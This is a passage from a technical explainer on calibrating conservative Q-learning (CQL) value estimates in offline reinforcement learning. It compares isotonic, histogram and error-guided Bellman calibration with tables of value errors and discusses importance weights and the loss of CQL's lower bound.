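The simpler maps, a straight-line correction and a purely isotonic one, did not help these critics and could make their Bellman errors worse. The researchers suggest that each round may require a change that such a map cannot express. With fixed bins, averaging the targets in each bin always gives another valid histogram, which the theory relies on. In a second test, the researchers stopped training the critics after only 100 updates, and all the maps then reduced the Bellman errors, some by a large amount.

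None of the critics in the Hopper benchmark was conservative. Van der Laan and Kallus list CQL among the methods after which their correction could be applied, but they did not test this. The case for using it on CQL values therefore rests on the theory and on tests with other kinds of critics.

Critics whose training was stopped early are probably the closest comparison, because their values can also be too low while still ranking states usefully. When FQE was stopped after four rounds in one simulation with $\gamma=0.985$, an isotonic correction reduced the mean squared value error by 22 per cent. In a simulator of customers who receive promotions, the hybrid method reduced the error of a neural network trained for ten rounds from 1.42 to 0.74, while an isotonic map reduced it only to 1.33. However, early stopping leaves out distant rewards in every state, whereas CQL's penalty depends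 on the policy's distance from the data, so CQL may destroy more information.

The evidence from Morimura's experiments is mixed. On a version of the customer simulator, ordinary Bellman calibration reduced the error of all four critics tested, by 10 to 28 per cent, and the error-guided version reduced it by 17 to 30 per cent. On three simulated robots, ordinary calibration made the average error larger:

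| Root-mean-square value error | No correction | Bellman calibration | Error-guided calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 25.66 | 29.48 | 22.98 |
| Hopper | 4.95 | 5.02 | 4.58 |
| Walker2d | 7.20 | 7.44 | 6.69 |

The robot test was demanding because the critic had learned the returns of a simple policy, most of the calibration data came from a medium policy, and the evaluated policy was an expert. The correction also ran for only three rounds, which at $\gamma=0.9$ would leave 73 per cent of a uniform gap. In a small artificial problem, ordinary calibration was worse than no correction after three rounds but better after ten. More rounds might also have helped in the robot test, but an engineer cannot assume that a correction will reduce the error.

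### Actions that the data rarely contain

Correcting a state value requires records of the actions that the policy would take. When those actions are rare in the data, a few steps receive very large weights. In their simulations, van der Laan and Kallus capped the weights at 20 and rescaled them to an average of 1. This makes the targets more stable, but it can change which policy they describe. Suppose there are two actions, and the policy takes one of them 80 per cent of the time, but that action makes up only 1 per cent of the data, so its weight should be 80. After capping and rescaling, the targets describe a policy that takes each action half the time. In the example with a repeating state, the corrected value would be 11.0 instead of 11.6.

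Several of the Hopper policies overlap little with the data, which is why the researchers corrected Q-values there. A recorded step already contains the action whose Q-value it tests, so the method only needs the policy to choose the next action, and no weights are necessary. But this can fail when the critic ranks actions in the wrong order, as CQL does in the repeating example:

| | Common action | Rare action | Policy's state value |
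|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 11.44 | 11.64 | 11.60 |
| CQL | 6.62 | 6.04 | 6.16 |
| Histogram with a bin for each action | 11.44 | 11.64 | 11.60 |
| Isotonic map | 10.20 | 10.20 | 10.20 |

The isotonic map cannot raise the rare action above the common one, so it merges them. The merged group contains nine common actions for every rare one, as in the data, so its value is 10.2, the return of the behaviour policy. A histogram with both actions in one bin would give the same result. The correction removes most of CQL's underestimation here, but the corrected value includes none of the policy's improvement over the data.

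Weights for individual actions also don't correct for states that the policy visits more often than the behaviour policy did. An occupancy ratio corrects for differences in both actions and states. It is how often the policy reaches a state and takes an action there, with later visits counting less, divided by how often that state-action pair appears in the data. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) applies an isotonic correction to estimates of this ratio, adjusting their size without reversing their order. But where the data barely cover the policy's path, the true ratios may be very large, and the value estimates remain highly variable.

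### Giving up the lower bound

A successful correction, like adding the penalty back, turns CQL's lower bound into an ordinary estimate. Suppose again that the recorded trials of the rare action average 1.4 by luck instead of 1.2. In the repeating example, CQL would value the policy at 7.76, still below its true value of 11.6. Calibrating on the same records would raise the value to 13.2, which is 1.6 too high. Calibrating on fresh records would avoid repeating this error, but fresh records have their own sampling errors, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

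Van der Laan and Kallus prove limits on the error with finite data, but the limits contain unspecified constants, so an engineer cannot subtract them from the corrected value to get a new lower bound.

Correcting the Q-values can also change which action ranks highest. A strictly increasing map preserves their order, but the histogram in the table above moves the rare action from second place to first. If that action did well in the recorded trials only by luck, choosing it is the mistake that the penalty was meant to prevent. It is therefore safer to use the corrected values only to forecast a finished policy's return, and to use the conservative values to choose its actions.
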